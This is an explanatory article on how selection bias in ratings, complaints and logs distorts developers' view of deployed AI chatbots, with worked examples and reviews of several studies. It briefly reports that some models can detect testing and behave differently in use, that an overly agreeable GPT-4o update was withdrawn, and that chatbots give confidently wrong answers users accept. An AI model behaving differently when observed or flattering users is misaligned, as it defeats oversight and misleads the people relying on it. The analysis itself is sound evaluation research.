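# Selection bias in the feedback developers get from deployed AI systems

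## What does a developer see of a deployed AI system, and what is missing?

Developers judge a deployed AI system partly by the ratings, complaints, session records and error logs they receive. These cover only part of what happened. If that part went better or worse than the rest, developers misjudge the system. It can look better or worse than it is, depending on who is missing from the records and why.

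A *case* is an occasion when someone brings a task to the system, even if the system doesn't answer or nobody records it. *True quality* is the share of all cases in a stated population that the system handled well. *Observed quality* is the share handled well among the cases for which the developer has any verdict. *Selection bias* is the gap between observed and true quality that arises because the cases with a verdict differ from the others.

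### From a tax question to a dashboard

A freelance translator with a new client abroad does not know which form to use to declare the income. She could ask a chatbot, but her case can disappear at several points before it reaches a product manager's chart.

She first has to decide to ask. If the chatbot answered a similar question badly last spring, or a colleague told her never to trust it with taxes, she goes to an accountant instead, and the developer has no record of that. People who drop out at this stage expect the system to fail them, in some cases because it has failed them before.

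Even if she does ask, she may not get an answer. Many chatbots pass requests through a filter, a separate program that screens for topics the company wants to avoid, and the model itself can also decline. If either wrongly classifies her question as off limits, she gets a polite refusal and there is no answer for anyone to grade. Outcomes exist only for the cases that an earlier decision let through, a situation called *selective labels*. The graded data therefore leaves out everyone who was refused, including people whose requests were fine.

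Now suppose the chatbot answers but names the wrong form. The answer reads well and she is no tax expert, so she files the form and learns of the mistake when the tax office writes to her eight months later. Errors that users do not notice are missing from the developer's record of failures. Some of these users also click thumbs-up, which gives the developer misleading feedback where there might have been none and makes the system look better than it is.

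If she does notice, she can rate the answer, complain, argue with the chatbot, or close the window and phone an accountant. According to Morandi and Viswanathan's *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), only a small fraction of users leave any rating or comment. The rest are missing from this feedback, some because they were content and some because they had given up.

Whatever the user does then has to reach a database. The app may crash before it sends her click. She may have switched logging off, which Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a guide for designers of AI products, advises companies to allow. She may also complain somewhere else. The guide tells teams to look for feedback in app-store reviews, on Twitter, in email and in call centres, which suggests that many complaints may land outside the product's own log.

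Finally, a thumbs-down can go straight into an average, but a comment such as "this was the wrong form and I got a fine" has no effect until a person or another program reads it. Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* calls for a process to handle open-ended comments that a machine may not be able to interpret. Without such a process, a company loses the comments of the users who put the most effort into giving feedback.

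### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a survey answer or a bug report. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as copying an answer, rephrasing a question or leaving. Google PAIR uses "implicit feedback" more loosely, for any data on user behaviour in the product's logs, including the time of day at which people open the app. That kind of data may help with planning server capacity, but it doesn't show whether the translator got the right form.

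Chatbot users can also give feedback in their replies. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) follows a classification that Don-Yehiya and colleagues published in 2024, which has one positive category, praise, and four negative ones. In the negative ones, the translator might rephrase her question, tell the chatbot that the form is wrong, tell it so and explain how to correct it, or ask for something the answer left out. All of this counts as implicit feedback. Even a blunt "that's wrong" is implicit, because she typed it to get a better answer and the developer learns of it only if somebody goes through the conversation. If she moves on to a question about train times, that does not count as feedback.

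Neither sort of feedback carries much detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that comments and clicks tend towards a coarse accept or reject, so a developer who sees a thumbs-down on the tax answer can't tell whether the form was wrong or the explanation too long. Behaviour is even harder to interpret. Google PAIR warns that someone may interact with an item out of passing curiosity, or to get rid of it. The translator who copies the chatbot's answer may be about to act on it, or she may be sending it to her accountant because she doubts it.

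Product teams usually watch some mix of the following measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and stars | Verdicts that users chose to give on an answer | Everyone who did not click |
| Complaints and bug reports | Failures that users noticed and described | Failures that users missed or shrugged off |
| Rephrasings and corrections | Signs of trouble inside a conversation | Users who left after one bad answer |
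| Answers copied, suggestions accepted | Output that users apparently meant to use | Whether the output was right |
| Time spent and clicks | Activity | Whether the activity got anyone anywhere |
| Returning users | People who came back within a day, week or month | Why the others stayed away |
| Error and delay logs | Requests on which the software registered a fault | Wrong answers that arrived without a technical fault |

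Companies know that some of these are poor measures of success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks and says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. That is hard to see from outside, since satisfied and disgusted users both just stop typing. OpenAI also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This is a weak measure of how well the chatbot handled a tax question, because the translator needs a tax form only once a year, and whether she comes back next week mostly depends on whether she uses the chatbot for other things.

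### Tests before release, traffic after it

Before release, developers can get a verdict on every answer by running the system on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions for which somebody has already written down the right answers. If a benchmark contains a question about foreign freelance income, the answer key names the correct form, and a program can check the system's answer against it. Morandi and Viswanathan point out that production traffic, the stream of requests from real users, mostly comes without right answers. When the translator asks the same question, the right form may depend on where she lives and how much she earned, which she may not have mentioned. Finding out whether the chatbot got it right would take a tax adviser and some time.

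Even when every answer in a benchmark is marked, the benchmark may not reflect real use, because the people who built it chose the questions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics. They add that the same input can produce different outputs, so a chatbot that names the right form in the test may name a different one to the translator. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may act differently in use. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* similarly says that offline evaluation suits the early development of a feature but cannot show how a change to the model helps or hurts users in production.

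So developers also measure after release. Rao and colleagues call this monitoring, which they define as any measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. They sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. These categories help explain how a dashboard can show no problems while the tax answers are wrong. Operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure, and computers can record much of that automatically. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, which for the translator's question requires judging whether the answer is correct.

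### Three ways for a verdict to go missing

Not every gap in the verdicts does harm. The theory for telling which ones do goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Textbooks now distinguish three kinds of missing data. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that Rubin's paper defines "missing at random" but does not mention "missing completely at random". *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* therefore gives him slightly too much credit by attributing the whole classification to him.

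Data are *missing completely at random* if every case has the same chance of being missing. The textbook example is a weighing scale whose battery runs out. A chatbot example would be a storage fault that erases a random tenth of the verdicts, good and bad alike. The developer would have fewer verdicts, but the share of good ones would be the same on average. A random sample of all conversations is also representative on average, which is why a *random audit*, a review of cases picked by chance regardless of the feedback they received, is so valuable.

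Data are *missing at random* if the chance of being missing is the same for all cases that are alike in the recorded facts. The name can mislead, because the gaps may still follow a strong pattern. Suppose a chatbot's website shows the rating buttons under every answer, while its phone app hides them in a menu, so phone users rate less often. On each device, good and bad answers are equally likely to be rated. The raw average then gives website answers too much weight. If the chatbot does worse on phones, perhaps because people type shorter questions there, the average overstates the system's quality. The developer can correct this by averaging the ratings for each device separately and weighting each average by that device's share of the traffic.

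The developer can make this repair only if the log records the device. Without that record, the developer cannot separate the two groups, and the same gaps then belong under the next heading.

Data are *missing not at random* if whether a verdict is missing depends on the verdict itself, even among cases alike in every recorded respect. For example, if users who got the right tax form close the window without rating it, while users who spotted a wrong one click thumbs-down, the ratings make the chatbot look worse than it is. If pleased users instead click thumbs-up out of politeness and annoyed ones leave without rating, the chatbot looks better than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan apply the concept to chatbot ratings and assume that unhappy users are more likely to respond. Microsoft's design guideline warns instead that people with moderate views will not respond, and how that affects the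 average depends on which extreme is more common.

Seaman and colleagues also found that writers use "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, while most later writers mean every pattern that could have occurred. The wider sense is probably more useful for a feedback channel that is still collecting clicks.

### Wald's aircraft

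The standard example of data missing not at random comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers return from combat with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines. The officers want to armour the fuselage, but the mathematician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there did not come back.

Wald's reasoning is sound, but the popular story about him is less well supported. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman checked the sources and at first found very little evidence for the story's most striking details. Wald's wartime memoranda are dense mathematics and contain no advice on what the military should do. Casselman withdrew some of his scepticism in a postscript, after the statistician Stephen Stigler pointed him to a note by W. Allen Wallis, Wald's colleague in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia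 University. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft and devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part was. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, quotes this passage, which dates from 1980, and also traces the well-known picture of an aircraft with red dots. Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, made it around 2005 by placing fictitious dots on an outline that Liu takes to be a transport plane. The idea is Wald's, but neither Casselman nor Liu cites a record of him overruling the officers or of anyone moving the armour. Analysts did use his method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, according to the publisher's note on Wald (1980).

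Wald's actual work is closer to a developer's problem than the legend is. His memoranda, published as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), start from the number of planes that went into combat and the number that came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In his first numerical example, 400 planes set out and 380 return, 320 of them untouched and 60 with between one and five hits. He has no hit counts for the 20 lost planes. But if only enemy fire brings planes down, and each hit is equally dangerous, the only survival rate that fits these numbers is about 85% per hit. When Wald allowed later hits to be more dangerous than earlier ones, he could only work out limits for the rate. He could draw conclusions about planes that nobody could inspect, but only by making assumptions about how they were lost.

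### Performance on which cases?

Wald also knew how many planes had taken off. A developer knows how many requests reached the log, but not how many people never made one. So "performance" means little until someone says which cases it covers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people have the translator's question. Twenty never ask the chatbot. The other 80 make legitimate requests, and the chatbot refuses 20 and answers 60, naming the right form in 48 of those answers. It is then right on 80% of *answered requests*, but it serves 60% of *all legitimate requests* and 48% of *all the tasks people would have brought* to a chatbot they trusted.

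All three figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. Answered requests show how often the chatbot misleads people. A decision about loosening the filter should also count refused requests, because otherwise a chatbot could raise its score by refusing every hard question. To measure how useful the product is to freelancers in general, the company also has to consider those who stayed away, who don't appear in the log. The 48% figure counts them as people the chatbot failed to serve, though it might have answered many of them correctly had they asked.

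"Handled well" also needs a careful definition. Morandi and Viswanathan set out to estimate the share of interactions that a human would rate satisfactory. This measure leaves out everyone who never asked. It also depends on who does the rating. In the translator's case, a tax adviser would fail the answer, but the translator would have passed it until the letter came.

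## When does missing feedback make a system look better or worse than it is?

Ratings make a system look worse than it is when disappointed users are more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones, and better than it is when satisfied users are more likely to.

Call true quality *q*. Let *r1* be the response rate after a good outcome, meaning the probability that a case the system handled well yields a verdict, and *r0* the response rate after a bad outcome. Out of N cases, the system handles qN well and users rate q·r1·N of them. It handles (1 − q)N badly and users rate (1 − q)·r0·N of those. Suppose for now that every rating is correct, so good answers only get a thumbs-up and bad ones only a thumbs-down. Observed quality is then the number of good ratings divided by the number of all ratings, and N cancels out:

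observed quality = q·r1 / (q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0)

The same thing is easier to use as odds, the number of good cases for each bad one. A quality of 80% means odds of 4. Dividing the good ratings by the bad ones gives

observed odds = true odds × r1/r0

The bias depends on the ratio of the two response rates, r1 and r0, and not on how high they are. If the rates are equal, the ratings are right on average even if only one user in a thousand leaves one.

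*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows, equivalently, that the bias equals the covariance of quality and response, divided by the overall response rate. Covariance measures how far two things go together, and here it is positive if good cases get rated more often than bad ones. If a case counts as 1 when it went well and 0 when it went badly, the covariance is q(1 − q)(r1 − r0), where q is the share of cases that went well, and r1 and r0 are the response rates for good and bad cases. Because the covariance is divided by the overall response rate, a gap of a few percentage points between r1 and r0 can cause a large bias when few people respond.

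### Three examples

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | True quality | r1 | r0 | Ratings show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointed users respond more | 80% | 1% | 4% | 50% |
| Satisfied users respond more | 80% | 4% | 1% | 94% |
| New, more agreeable version of the first system | 75% | 1% | 2% | 60% |

If the first row describes 100,000 cases, the system handles 80,000 well and 20,000 badly. Users click thumbs-up in 1% of the good cases and thumbs-down in 4% of the bad ones, which produces 800 of each. The feedback therefore suggests a 50% success rate, when the true rate is 80%. The covariance version gives the same 30-point underestimate, since 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.03), divided by the overall response rate of 1.6%, is −30 percentage points.

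Gaps of this size may occur in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose raw feedback put its quality at 34%, while they estimated its true quality at 83%. If one ratio held for all its traffic, unhappy users would have to be about nine times as likely to respond as happy ones to produce that gap. The 83% comes from their own correction method, not from checking the answers, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. They also ran a simulation where the true quality was known, using 10,232 answers that GPT-4 had already scored and hiding most of the scores. The raw average was off by 2.5 points when unhappy users were no more likely to respond than happy ones, since some topics still drew more feedback than others, and by 43 points when unhappy users were up to 30 times as likely to respond.

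In the second row the response rates have changed places, and the same system appears to succeed 94% of the time.

In the third row, the developer replaces the first system with one that is worse but more agreeable, so fewer people complain. Of 100,000 cases, the new system handles 25,000 badly, up from 20,000. Thumbs-down still fall from 800 to 500, because only 2% of disappointed users click, down from 4%. Thumbs-up fall only from 800 to 750. The share of ratings that are positive therefore rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of cases handled well falls from 80% to 75%. Deployed models can be too agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for this reason.

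### Why more ratings do not help

More ratings narrow the margin of error but don't reduce the bias, which doesn't depend on the number of ratings in any of the formulas above. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 100,000 cases a month, the first system collects 1,600 ratings, and the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With a hundred times the traffic, it collects 160,000 ratings, and the margin shrinks to about 0.25 points. The chart shows about 50% in both months, but the true figure is 80%.

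He splits the error of any average into three factors:

error = correlation between response and quality × √((1 − f)/f) × spread of quality

Here f is the share of all cases that yield a verdict, and the spread is the standard deviation of quality across cases. The identity is exact regardless of why people respond, provided their answers are true.

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. He roughly guessed that the late polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Using a large survey that he could check against the result, he estimated the correlation between responding and supporting Trump at about −0.005. With an average response rate of 1%, that corresponds to Trump supporters responding at a rate 0.1 percentage points below everyone else's. Even this small difference makes the 2.3 million answers only about as informative as 400 from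 a random sample, with a margin of error of 5 points instead of 0.06.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 on a survey of 60,000 people, which the pollster had matched to the adult population by traits such as sex and race. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative about Trump's share of the vote as 19 random ones, and the 85 in Vermont were as informative as 12. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) also estimates an effective sample of a dozen or two respondents per state, and concludes that recruiting more people from the same panel adds little.

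The problem is much worse for the chatbot in the first example than for the pollsters. The quality estimate from its 160,000 ratings is off by 30 points, roughly the error one would expect from two cases picked at random. A random audit of 100 cases would typically be off by about 4 points.

Unlike having more users, getting a larger share of them to respond can reduce the bias, and if everyone responded there would be none. But a pop-up that doubles both response rates leaves the first system's ratings at 50%. It helps only if it raises the response rate of satisfied users by a larger factor than that of disappointed users. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the size of the bias, and warns that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to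 respond may even increase the bias.

Developers also can't find the bias by studying the ratings more closely. As Meng points out, every rating comes from someone who responded, so the ratings alone contain no direct information about how responding relates to quality. Pollsters can later check their estimates against the election result, but a chatbot's developer has no such result and has to bring in outside knowledge or check some of the unrated cases.

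### Can biased ratings still compare two versions?

A developer might accept that the ratings are biased but argue that this doesn't matter when comparing versions. If the bias always lowers ratings by 30 points, it affects the old and new versions equally, and the better one still scores higher.

Statisticians have disagreed about how useful a large but biased pandemic survey was. Reinhart and Tibshirani ran the COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey among American Facebook users, and it drew about 250,000 responses a week. Bradley and colleagues calculated that, for estimating the national vaccination rate, those responses contained no more information than a random sample of 20. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that the survey overstated vaccination. It also overstated vaccination in India, where *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination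 data* (2023) found it less accurate than another survey about a tenth of its size. But Reinhart and Tibshirani built the survey to detect changes, and they argue that it can do this "provided the biases do not change or only change slowly over time".

Their evidence from ranking the states is more convincing than their evidence from trends over time. In most states the survey's vaccination figures tracked the official ones closely over time, but the share of people vaccinated was rising everywhere, so almost any survey whose figures also rose would have scored well. Bradley and colleagues had found that the survey overstated how fast the rate rose. On a date when the survey was close to its least accurate, it would still have taken a random sample of almost 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately, though the same data were worth only 20 respondents for another question.

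For ratings, the condition that the biases stay put has an exact form. Write the odds equation once for each version and divide:

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (new r1/r0) ÷ (old r1/r0)

The comparison between versions is valid only if r1/r0 is the same for both. *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption for medical data. It assumes that, among similar people, the treatment doesn't change how many times more likely a person with a good outcome is to enter the sample than a person with a bad one. Medical researchers routinely rely on this in case-control studies, where they deliberately recruit a far larger share of the sick than of the healthy. As *Bounding bias due to selection* (2018) notes, this unequal recruitment does not by itself bias the odds ratio.

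The agreeable version does not meet the condition. True odds fall from 4 to 3, but r1/r0 doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, so observed odds rise from 1 to 1.5. Even if r0 had fallen only from 4% to 3%, the ratings would have stayed at exactly 50% while quality fell from 80% to 75%.

An A/B test doesn't remove selection bias from feedback. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version, which makes the two groups alike at the start. Users still decide whether to rate, though, and the version can influence that decision. If it does so only by changing the quality of answers, users will rate equally good answers at the same rate in both versions. But a new tone, a longer apology or a more confident style can change whether somebody complains about the same wrong answer.

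A developer can sometimes tell which way the comparison errs. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that if two things both raise the chance of getting into the sample and do not reinforce each other, the observed odds ratio is no higher than the true one. So if the new version and good answers both make people rate more, and the new version's extra ratings do not come disproportionately from good answers, then an apparent improvement is real (random error aside). But the developer has to know these facts about the response rates and can't learn them from the ratings.

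Even when r1/r0 is the same for both versions, differences in percentage points are unreliable. Suppose again that the true share of satisfied users falls from 80% to 75%. If disappointed users are four times as likely to respond in both versions, the share of positive ratings falls from 50% to 43%. If satisfied users are four times as likely to respond, it falls from 94% to 92%. The odds ratio between versions is correct in both cases, but a developer looking at percentages on a dashboard could mistake the first drop for a crisis and dismiss the second as noise.

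### When the button or the users change

The ratio r1/r0 can also change without any change to the model. Suppose the first system's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are in a menu, where mainly annoyed users look for them. A designer then puts the buttons under every answer, and r1 rises from 1% to 3% while r0 rises from 4% to 6%. Both rates rise by two points, but the ratio doubles, and the share of positive ratings goes from 50% to 67% while quality stays at 80%.

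New users can produce the same jump. Suppose the product launches in a second country, where the system also handles 80% of cases well but people rate 2% of both good and bad answers. Once half the traffic comes from there, the combined ratings again reach 67%. A team that shipped a new model in the same month would probably credit the model for the increase.

Changes in who responds can also distort polls. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, support for Mitt Romney appeared to surge. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) found that less than half of the variation in support remained after adjusting for respondents' party. The apparent surge was mostly due to Democrats becoming temporarily less willing to answer polls, and few people had changed sides.

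A shifting response rate can also hide a real change. The National Research Council describes American surveys in which volunteering did not appear to decline over time, although other measures of community life did. Volunteers are more willing to answer surveys, so they probably made up a growing share of respondents as response rates fell. They were more willing even within demographic groups, so the usual reweighting by traits such as age and sex could not remove the bias. Similarly, a chatbot's ratings could hold steady while overall satisfaction falls, if loyal users keep giving feedback and others stop.

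A correction for missing feedback can stop working even if the feedback button and the panel of raters stay the same. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* applied a correction from one presidential election to the next, and it mostly worked. It missed several of the districts where the Republican vote had grown fastest, and the suggested reason is that a panel is least likely to have recruited a party's newest supporters. A correction that a developer fits to this year's users may fail in the same way on next year's.

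### Complain, leave or fail to notice

Whether ratings make a system look better or worse than it is depends mostly on what people do after a bad answer. If they complain, r0 is high and the system looks worse. Programmers show some sign of this. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 professional developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked a thumb on only 0.6% of turns, but a language model that judged the tone of their messages found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Counting only those turns, the assistant succeeded one time in eight. Unless it really did fail seven times in eight, tone made it look worse than it was, probably because a programmer who wants working code has to say what is wrong with the first attempt and gains nothing by praising it.

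If disappointed users leave without giving feedback, r0 falls and the ratings look better. If they never return, their future cases are missing too. Nam and colleagues found that people who stopped using the assistant had been somewhat more negative beforehand, though the correlation was weak (0.15).

Users who miss a mistake and click thumbs-up, as the translator might have done, break the assumption that ratings are correct, so the formula needs another term. Suppose that in the first system, where q is 80%, people who miss an error behave like satisfied users, and 1% of them click thumbs-up. If users notice every failure, 50% of ratings are positive, as before. If they miss half the failures, 69% are positive, and if they miss nine in ten, 92% are. The system's quality is the same in all three cases, and so is the rate at which users who notice a failure complain. The ratings make the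 system look worse than it is until users miss about 70% of the failures, and better than it is beyond that point.

Silence distorts the estimate even more if the developer counts it as success. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of trouble. A developer who counted every conversation without such a sign as a success would have reported a success rate of about 87%, compared with 37% by the language model's count. The 79% is not comparable to the 70% threshold above because it includes people who saw the mistake and left without reporting it.

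## Who rates or complains, and which failures leave no sign?

Very few users of AI assistants rate anything. The available figures range from roughly one answer in a thousand to one interaction in twenty, and sources differ on whether the people who rate are mostly pleased or mostly annoyed. Users didn't complain about most of the failures that Potts and Sudhof found in ChatGPT conversations, but most of the failures without a complaint came from conversations in which the user typed only one message.

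### How often people click

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, give feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems. They take this range from a 2025 "defensive publication" by Morandi and S. Gupta, a type of document published to stop others from patenting an idea. Nobody has to review the numbers in such documents. The range is still believable, because the Google programmers whom Nam and colleagues studied clicked on 0.6% of turns, which is near the low end.

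ChatGPT's rate looks lower still. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures for a rough estimate. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI and had data that outsiders don't see. They sampled one conversation in 10,000 from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 answers that a user had rated and then followed with another message. Daily traffic grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages over that year, so the sample should contain roughly 50 million messages. That works out to about one rated answer in 800.

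The real click rate must be somewhat higher, because this count leaves out people who rated an answer and then stopped. The sample may also have excluded some traffic. But even triple the estimate would be below 0.5%.

These rates don't all measure the same thing. Someone who clicks once in a ten-turn conversation has rated 10% of the turns but 100% of the conversations, so a company can report a much higher rate by counting conversations.

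### Where the 34% and the 83% come from

The same defensive publication reports the figures for the deployed system, whose user ratings implied a quality of 34% when its estimated quality was 83%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) repeat both figures without checking them independently, and they leave it to future work to confirm them on a production system where the correct answers are known.

The 83% figure is the weaker of the two. In their 2026 simulation, Morandi and Viswanathan also tested the core method of the 2025 publication, and it estimated 36% when the true value was 62%. In 50 repetitions with new random draws, the method's 95% interval never included the true value. The 83% figure probably came from that method, and if so, it could be far off.

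The method corrected too little in the simulation, which would suggest that the deployed system was even better than 83% only if its unhappy users were more likely than happy ones to leave ratings. The simulation assumed this without testing it. The 49-point gap shows how much a correction can change a result, but it is poor evidence of how good the system was.

### Are raters mostly pleased or mostly annoyed?

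Morandi and Viswanathan write that people give feedback because something delighted them or, far more often, something broke. They say industry surveys find 1.5 to 6 negative responses for every positive one across business software, online shops and helpdesks, but they don't name the surveys.

ChatGPT's ratings look nothing like this. Of the roughly 60,000 that Chatterji and colleagues examined, 86% were thumbs-up, or about six for every thumbs-down.

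An 86% share of positive ratings could mean that ChatGPT is good, that its happy users click more, or both. The ratings alone can't show which, so they could make ChatGPT look better or worse than it is. If happy and unhappy users were equally likely to click, 86% of all answers would be good. If unhappy users were twice as likely to click, the figure would be about 92%. If happy users were three times as likely, it would be about 67%.

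The 86% is also subject to selection bias because it covers only ratings that the user followed with another message. It leaves out people who clicked thumbs-down and closed the window, as well as people who clicked thumbs-up and left with what they wanted. It is hard to say which group is bigger.

Whether feedback leans toward complaints or praise probably depends on the kind of product. People go to a helpdesk because something has already gone wrong. In contrast, 73% of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, and only about 4% of consumer messages concern programming, where users have a reason to report errors. A developer who applies another product's ratio of complaints to praise could therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

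There is even less evidence about the raters' ages and occupations. Chatterji and colleagues had self-reported ages for some users and broad job categories for others, which they used to describe what different groups ask for. But they split their quality figures by topic and type of request, so the figures don't show whether how often users rate responses varies with age or occupation.

### Reading satisfaction from the next message

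Because so few users click a rating, a developer can look for signs of satisfaction in what the user types next. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one user message at random from each. A language model then classified each case as Good, Bad or Unknown based on signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Good cases outnumbered Bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one by July 2025.

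ChatGPT may well have improved over those months, but people also changed what they used it for. Between July 2024 and June 2025, requests to produce something fell from almost half of messages to about 35%, while questions rose to just over half. Questions have a higher ratio of Good to Bad than requests to produce something, so the change in use could explain part of the improvement in the overall ratio.

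The labels themselves are a bigger problem. To test the model, three people labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa between the model and the majority human label was 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.27, and kappa among the humans was only 0.20. For whether a message was about work, kappa between the model and the humans was 0.83.

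The human annotators saw the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of the earlier conversation, but not the chatbot's answer, so they were judging the user's mood and couldn't judge whether the answer was right. Chatterji and colleagues kept the classifier because they think the low scores mostly show how hard it is to infer satisfaction from text. That is a fair reading, but the rise from three to four is based on the same kind of text.

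They also compared the labels with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After a thumbs-up, the next message was 9.5 times as likely to get a Good label as a Bad one, while after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally likely. The Unknown cases split roughly evenly between thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

The classifier missed at least half of the users who had just clicked thumbs-down. Out of every 100 ratings, 86 are thumbs-up, and the classifier labels about eight of those Bad. The other 14 are thumbs-down, and it labels at most seven of those Bad. More than half of the Bad labels therefore go to users who had said they liked the answer. The two errors roughly cancel, so the overall ratio of Good to Bad labels is close to the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel for a single topic or a new model.

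The classifier reads the user's next message "if one exists", so a case where the user has left can't count as either Good or Bad. The ratio describes only conversations that continued, and these may be a minority of the sample. Because the sample takes one message from each conversation, the ratio excludes every conversation with only one user message. Such conversations make up 63% of the part of WildChat that Potts and Sudhof studied, though the share on ChatGPT itself may differ. The ratio makes ChatGPT look better than it is if disappointed users tend to leave while satisfied ones carry on, and worse if satisfied users take their answer and go while disappointed ones stay to argue.

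### Failures without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof tried to judge conversations directly, including those in which the user showed no reaction. They used WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and were mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof started with 478,498 English conversations, removed those that ended in an immediate refusal or that the dataset marks as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

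In the first stage of annotation, three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation turn by turn with signals from a list of 63. Fifty of the signals concern the AI, such as quietly not doing what the user asked, and 13 concern the user, such as frustration. In the second stage, Opus 4.6 received a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible, invisible or mixed.

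Potts and Sudhof hid the conversation from the model that judges it because models agreed more when they saw only the tags. Opus and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.84 when they judged failures from the tags alone and 0.62 when they read the conversations directly. For the type of failure, the kappas were 0.81 and 0.52.

The higher scores offer limited reassurance, because two readers who get the same notes have less to disagree about and can agree even when the notes are wrong. The two researchers each read 100 conversations to identify the types of failure, but considered a thorough human review impractical because checking a single conversation can take extensive research. The results therefore depend on how well language models judge conversations.

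This method classified 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations as failures. Of these, 49,368 (79%) were invisible, 7,632 (12%) were visible and 5,557 (9%) were mixed. Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several.

The most common type is the *walkaway*, in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. In a *silent mismatch*, the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that neither remarks on it. In a *confidence trap*, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each of these three types is more common than all visible failures combined. In a *contradiction unravel*, the AI contradicts itself. The remaining types are the *drift*, the *death spiral*, the *partial recovery* and the *mystery failure*, a catch-all that the annotator used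 for only ten conversations.

In one of their examples, a user asks which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT answers Baltimore. The user asks for the number, and ChatGPT gives 348 homicides. The user then asks about Chicago and gets 492. When the user asks again which city had the most, ChatGPT says Chicago. The failure counts as invisible because the user never openly objects, but somebody who asks about Chicago at that point probably suspects that the first answer was wrong. Invisible failures therefore include some that users noticed.

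### Two versions of the study

Potts and Sudhof have published two versions of this study, and their failure rates are far apart.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 168,563 | 100,000 |
| Main annotating model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Signals on the list | 28 | 63 |
| Conversations that failed | 18% | 63% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 78% | 79% |
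| The same share where the user sent several messages | 55% | 50% |
| Invisible failures as a share of all conversations | 14% | 49% |

The failure rate tripled between the two versions when the annotating model and the list of signals changed. Both versions use WildChat, so worse chatbots can't explain the increase.

The invisible share stayed close to 79% in both versions, but a developer also needs the failure rate to work out how much treating silence as success overstates the success rate. By the first version's count, this method gives 96% when the true rate is 82%, an overstatement of 14 points. By the second version's count, the overstatement is 50 points. The size of the error depends almost entirely on what the annotators call a failure.

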